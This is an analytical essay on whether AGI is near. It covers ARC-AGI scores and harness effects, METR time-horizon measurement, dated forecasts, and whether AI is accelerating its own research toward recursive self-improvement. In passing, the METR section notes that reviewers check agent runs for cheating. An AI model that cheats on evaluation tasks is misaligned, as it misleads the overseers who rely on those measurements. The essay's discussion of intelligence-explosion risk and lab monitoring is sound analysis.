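| Early model scores | 0% (GPT-3) | Single digits | Under 1% |
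| Later scores | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize also says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that every game is within human ability. OpenAI's 48% is an efficiency score, which falls when a player wastes moves.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are evidence against the claim that larger language models are enough. Four years of growth, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the score from 0% to about 5%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to ARC Prize. The competition limited entrants' compute. Many of the year's best methods had a system repeatedly check and revise its answer.

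Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can see and remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. These keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. With them, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the rise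 from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the earlier scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth.

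Memory doesn't explain the whole result, though, and the newer model, Astra, must have contributed a great deal. Sol scored 38.3% with those features. Astra scored 99.9% with similar ones, on private games that were harder, judging by Sol's scores under the Standard harness.

Astra's results are hard to reconcile with some of the critics' stronger statements. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra also wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, which is close to what Sutton said language models don't do. Its weights stayed fixed, so it did all of this learning in context.

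Counting moves leaves out what a player learned beforehand. Astra may have trained on a vast number of games, including ones built to resemble the public examples, and under Chollet's definition that preparation would count against it. Astra was also expensive to run. Its two runs at maximum effort cost about $17,000 and $26,000 for the set of games, while a human tester cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

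The games are also small and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize itself stresses this in declining to call Astra AGI. The games take hours at most, so they can't show whether a system would still be improving after six months in a job. They also leave LeCun's objection largely unanswered, because a grid of coloured squares involves no friction, weight or breakage. A model that masters a new game may still be unreliable at ordinary work.

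### When is an addition a new idea?

OpenAI can describe Astra's result as a success for today's methods, because the memory features were ordinary product settings. A sceptic can reply that the same model scored 62.7% without them, so something other than a bigger network accounts for the difference. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% under ARC Prize's conditions. Marcus could point out that the search programs and maze solvers Astra wrote are the kind of symbolic machinery he has recommended for decades. A defender of scaling would answer that no engineer wrote them, and that a sufficiently capable model creates symbolic programs when a task requires them.

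Sutskever thinks the distinction between scaling and new ideas blurs once developers look for better ways to use their compute. "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" he asked Patel. But he also offers a way to sharpen it with the example of a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece, for instance, can tell that something went wrong without playing to the end. He says a developer can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. An addition like that saves compute, so it makes sense to count it as part of scaling. An addition is a new idea if the old method couldn't reach the same result with any affordable amount of compute.

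By that standard, the memory features fall somewhere in between. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum under the Standard harness lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%, but no setting came near 99.9%. With OpenAI's features, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. More reasoning therefore did not make up for the lack of those features in this model. A later model might do as well using only its own notes, in which case the features would look like a shortcut rather than a new idea.

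Sutton's "bitter lesson" instead distinguishes scaling from other approaches by whether the model or its engineers supplied the knowledge. A memory system that engineers tune by hand for each kind of task is the kind of method he expects to fall behind. One that the model learns to manage itself would count as scaling in his sense, even if building it took a brilliant discovery. So a single invention could prove Sutton right about method and Sutskever right about the need for research, and OpenAI could still call it the next step in scaling.

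Whether today's methods are enough for AGI affects how much risk investors take. Sutskever says companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to use their resources, knowing that more data and compute will produce some return. Research offers no such assurance. A developer can plan for AGI by ordering chips if today's methods are enough, but more chips may not bring it any closer if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

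The two sides could settle part of this dispute by agreeing on a test in advance. Patel guesses that a new researcher at SSI becomes worth employing within about six months. An AI agent could do a job for the same period, with its weights fixed and a growing file of notes. If it improved about as much as the new researcher, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's claim that an agent must keep changing its weights. If it were still making first-day mistakes in month six, while agents with changing weights had stopped making them, it would be hard to keep describing continual learning as a routine engineering problem.

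## Is AGI only a few years away?

The fourth premise, that AGI will arrive within a few years, is easier to test than most of the others because developers have attached dates to their predictions and several of those dates have passed. The best-known measurements come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete.

### What the developers predicted

The table judges each forecast by its original wording, as of late November 2026.

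| Forecast | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No firm date | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Half right |
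| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write "essentially all of the code" in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Open |
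| Amodei, January 2026 | Models do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | End of 2030 | Open |

Amodei was right that AI would write much more code, but he expected this to happen sooner than it did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after Amodei spoke, at over 80%. But his forecast was about code in general, and Anthropic uses these tools more heavily than almost any other company.

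Companies did use agents in 2025, mainly to write software. But only 23% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey that year said they were scaling up an agent system anywhere in the business, which is weak evidence for the second half of Altman's sentence.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, which it defined as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Human interns also need help, so the claim isn't absurd, but OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*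 (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, so the automated researcher due in 2028 is a much harder target.

Three days before that announcement, Greg Brockman launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Cyprus Mail reports. The phrase "AGI era" has no defined threshold, so his claim can't be disproved, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's October figures don't settle whether Astra meets that definition, but they are poor evidence that it does, because agents fail more than half of the half-day research tasks.

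Amodei and Hassabis debated the timetable for AGI on stage at Davos in January 2026. Amodei stood by his dates, saying that some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code themselves and that models able to do AI research would speed up the development of the next ones. Hassabis answered that programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers. In the natural sciences, he said, checking an answer may take an experiment, and finding the right question is harder than answering it. Both men see unreleased models, so inside information alone can't explain their disagreement, which is largely about whether progress on checkable work predicts progress on other work.

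### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart is the most influential evidence for short timelines. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, and that developers compete for the top score.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. It can be written as

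P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The first five values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), and the last comes from METR.

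| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Most recent estimates are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a large share of the compute budget.

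The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed professionals were systematically slow or fast. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested possibility that could distort the doubling time as well.

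*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), by the Berkeley statistician who had responded to Alexandr Wang, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Because the best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from measuring ability by task length, though that doesn't explain the gains from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

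METR calls its values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed that it was no exaggeration to call the result "extremely noisy."

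In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Two other figures from the autumn are poor substitutes for a standard time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but on a test in which the model may not write out its reasoning. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, but he converted scores on Anthropic's internal index rather than running METR's tasks.

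### From 16 hours to a month

Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires about 3.4 doublings. That would take 14 months if task length doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from spring 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 or spring 2028. It would reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028 or in 2030.

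The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- *The starting point is right.* This matters less than it seems to. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date by five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.
- *The pace continues.* If effective compute starts growing half as fast from 2027, as it may, the doubling time could stretch from four months to eight. At that pace, 3.4 doublings take 27 months.
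- *Longer tasks don't become harder in some new way.* Fithian's curve is close to linear beyond 30 minutes, but few of METR's tasks go beyond a day.
- *Success half the time is enough.* Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon of Mythos Preview at 80% success at about four hours. Starting there, a month is 5.4 doublings away, or 22 to 38 months.
- *Tidy software tasks stand in for other work.*

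Even after these deductions, the trend is some evidence that AGI could arrive soon. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that people who dismissed short timelines as speculation used to ask for empirical trends and now have them, so anyone who expects AGI to take many decades has to explain why the trends will break. Yarrow Bouchard replied in a comment that a trend is no guide to the future without an account of what causes it, and that nobody prices shares by extrapolating last year's trend. She is right that a cause is needed, but growth in compute and reinforcement learning partly explains the trend. That explanation also gives a specific reason to expect slower progress if spending levels off.

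### Tidy tests and untidy work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and asked about 95% or 99%. METR says it can't measure the 99% horizon accurately because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But its curve allows a rough estimate. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% imply about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. A company may be happy with the 50% figure if it can check the work cheaply, but otherwise it will care about the 99% figure.

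Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If a manager can learn which tasks the agent always completes, it is more useful than you would expect from a 50% success rate.

Real work is usually messier than METR's tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: in the tests, a computer can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people who set the human times, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, given how stable the doubling time is, but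 his point about realism holds. METR compares its professionals to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's context. Someone who knows a project may need far less time for the same task.

Naam makes the best case that this gap matters for forecasts. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks only up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about 20 months without refuting them. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

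OpenAI's figures suggest why. Between March and October, the share of tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A METR-style curve through the midpoints of those ranges puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this reading, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

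The estimate is rough because each curve has only two points. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the figures understate the progress.

Judgement is harder still to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results fit what Hassabis said at Davos, though a year of progress on one kind of task can't show how long the rest will take.

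### What outside forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the companies give dates that range from 2027 to the next century. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest. Its November 2026 update appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from its panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good prediction records) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus pools forecasts from thousands of users. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

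| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
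| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every *task* better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

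Much of the spread in predicted dates comes from different definitions of AGI. An AI could take over AI research without being able to do a lawyer's job, and one that does most of a lawyer's job may still fail the institute's test in some other occupation. Metaculus's later date is for a milestone that requires a robot with good hands. Reliability matters too, because replacing a professional takes far more of it than passing a test once.

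But definitions can't explain the 69-year gap between the last two rows. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers evidently had not settled on one coherent forecast, and how AI Impacts asked the question affected the answer more than most real disagreements do. Their views also changed quickly, with the date for every task moving from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models.

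Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures, moved his median forecast for when AI will be able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He did so mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR called that estimate very uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but he puts the chance that AI takes over AI research that year below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

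### When the sceptics were wrong

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter disputed Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027, arguing that language models can't reason. His evidence included a top score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, compared with 84% for people, and GPT-4's poor results in five-digit arithmetic. Less than five months later, OpenAI's o3 had passed 75% on ARC. His argument about reliability has held up better. A research agent that invents even a small share of its results and then builds on them soon produces unusable work.

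Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis did better in 2025, when *The latest AI scaling graph* ridiculed a claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take more than an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed about three-quarters of two-to-four-hour research tasks. By October they failed just over half, so the claim may have been wrong mainly about the date.

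Even careful forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks it used then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, well below METR's later estimate. The researchers who measured Astra without written reasoning had predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and Astra may have reached it in 2026.

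### AI 2027 and "normal technology"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI matches the best programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. They presented this as a plausible path, and several of them expected it to take longer.

When AI Futures graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028. By November 2026, the same group had concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's acceleration of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real tasks agents can complete. These assessments can all be correct because they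 cover different things. The scenario could underestimate how much AI accelerates research and still be far too optimistic about how reliably agents do ordinary jobs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, think the usual argument about when AGI will arrive combines several separate questions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish the invention of new methods from the building of useful products, the adoption of those products and the institutional changes needed to benefit from them. These stages move at different speeds, and the later ones are slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around the new motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests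 but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

On this view, a model could pass every test in the table in 2027 and still take decades to change most people's work. The best objection is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. *AI 2027* begins with that use for this reason.

The two camps looked for common ground in a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that AI could keep failing at mundane tasks while beating most existing benchmarks. Higher benchmark scores therefore can't settle their dispute. An agent that could handle a stranger's ordinary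 office work for months, with few mistakes and little supervision, would be much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain.

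## Will AI speed up its own development?

The fifth premise is that AI will speed up AI research. This can mean that AI helps human researchers work faster, that it completes research projects without them, or that better AI builds better AI in a loop that keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips. Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence that AI helps researchers as proof of the accelerating loop. Compilers, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades, including the code of newer compilers, but this didn't lead to runaway progress in software.

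*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a similar split. Some observers see AI's growing role in AI labs as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. An AI could do all the research and still make slower progress every year if good ideas became hard enough to find.

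*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent warning about AI speeding up its own development. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that years of progress could then happen in months or less. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they don't claim that an intelligence explosion has started.

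### Faster researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures on how much AI helps. It reports that Claude's share of the company's code was over 80% in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller.

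Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public at the time. Investors would like a laboratory that improves its products faster every year, and Anthropic also sells the coding agent whose effect it was measuring. But the company presented the figures partly as a warning and disclosed many of their weaknesses.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

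The trial covered skilled developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and later results look different. In new data that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks.

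Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them have kept rising. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

### A faster laboratory

If everyone at Anthropic worked four times as fast, the company still wouldn't improve its models four times as fast, because the computers would take as long as before to run each experiment. One of the main disputes is over how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too high. It guesses that making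 researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

Anthropic has said it will have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached that point. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks to check.

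METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in its review of the February risk report. METR pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The new investigators examined internal test scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, this means the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without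 AI's help.

Staff using the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace of development would take a gain of about 40-fold. If a 12-fold gain coincided with a near doubling, that estimate was much too high, and it was even further off if the staff were exaggerating.

The 1.9 estimate should be treated with care. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found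 most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is fair, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

AI progress has accelerated before for reasons other than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR concluded that a breakthrough, a hiring spree or a batch of new data might have started Anthropic's latest acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

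Anthropic's finding that its pace had not doubled is closer to METR's result than it sounds. Mowshowitz notes that the company's estimates of the speed-up had risen to at least 1.5 times in September and then to about 1.7 times, both within METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its doubling threshold. Either way, METR found that most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant. Even if a better tool doubles a laboratory's pace once, the pace may not double again.

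### Research without people

Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic index that tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is the most striking published sign that AI is moving beyond assistance, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the first quarter of the work may be the easiest to automate.

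Claude does best when someone else has defined success. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In a harder test, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

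In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a scoreboard. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. The study covered only two questions, and the judges may have been harsh on someone else's answer to their own question. Still, one would expect this weakness in systems trained mostly on work that a computer can check, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had predicted it.

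The figures OpenAI gave when it announced its research intern in September are similarly mixed. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed needed human intervention. OpenAI had a reason to present its progress favourably, since it was considering a new funding round that month, according to Cyprus Mail. It still said that people set its research priorities.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. For Opus 4.5, the figure was 51%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, the test is better evidence of progress between models than of whether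 Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

Anthropic responds to this weakness by arguing that great ideas matter less than people think. Discoveries like the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, AI could drive most progress without having a brilliant idea. But even endless routine research would permanently speed up AI development only if its results kept pace with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

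### When a loop accelerates

Economists have a standard model of this race between effort and difficulty. Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and let E be the research effort. The growth rate of A is then

g = c × E^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality divides the pace by 2^β. In fields such as agriculture and semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

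With human researchers, E depends on hiring. If AI does all the research, E depends on A as well, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives

g = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

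Both cases in the example below start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use. The faster case also uses their values for λ and β, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The slower case keeps the same β but lowers r to 0.73, the bottom of the 90% interval for one of those areas.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
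| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.73 and 1.01 |
| First doubling of software quality | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| Ninth doubling | About 2 weeks | 21 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 8 years |
| Final pace compared with the first | 11 times as fast | About a fifth as fast |

In both cases AI does all the research. The data can't confidently tell them apart, because two of the three intervals extend below 1.

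The faster case also relies on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and a λ of 1 with β at 1.01 would put r just below the threshold. The two estimates depend on each other, though, so a lower λ would probably come with a lower β. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias r in either direction.

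Chan and colleagues give another reason why estimates of r may be too high. The estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from greater compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

The later rows of the faster case should not be taken literally, because the same arithmetic makes software quality infinite after about 19 months. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a two-week doubling would have to come from improvements to existing models. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits.

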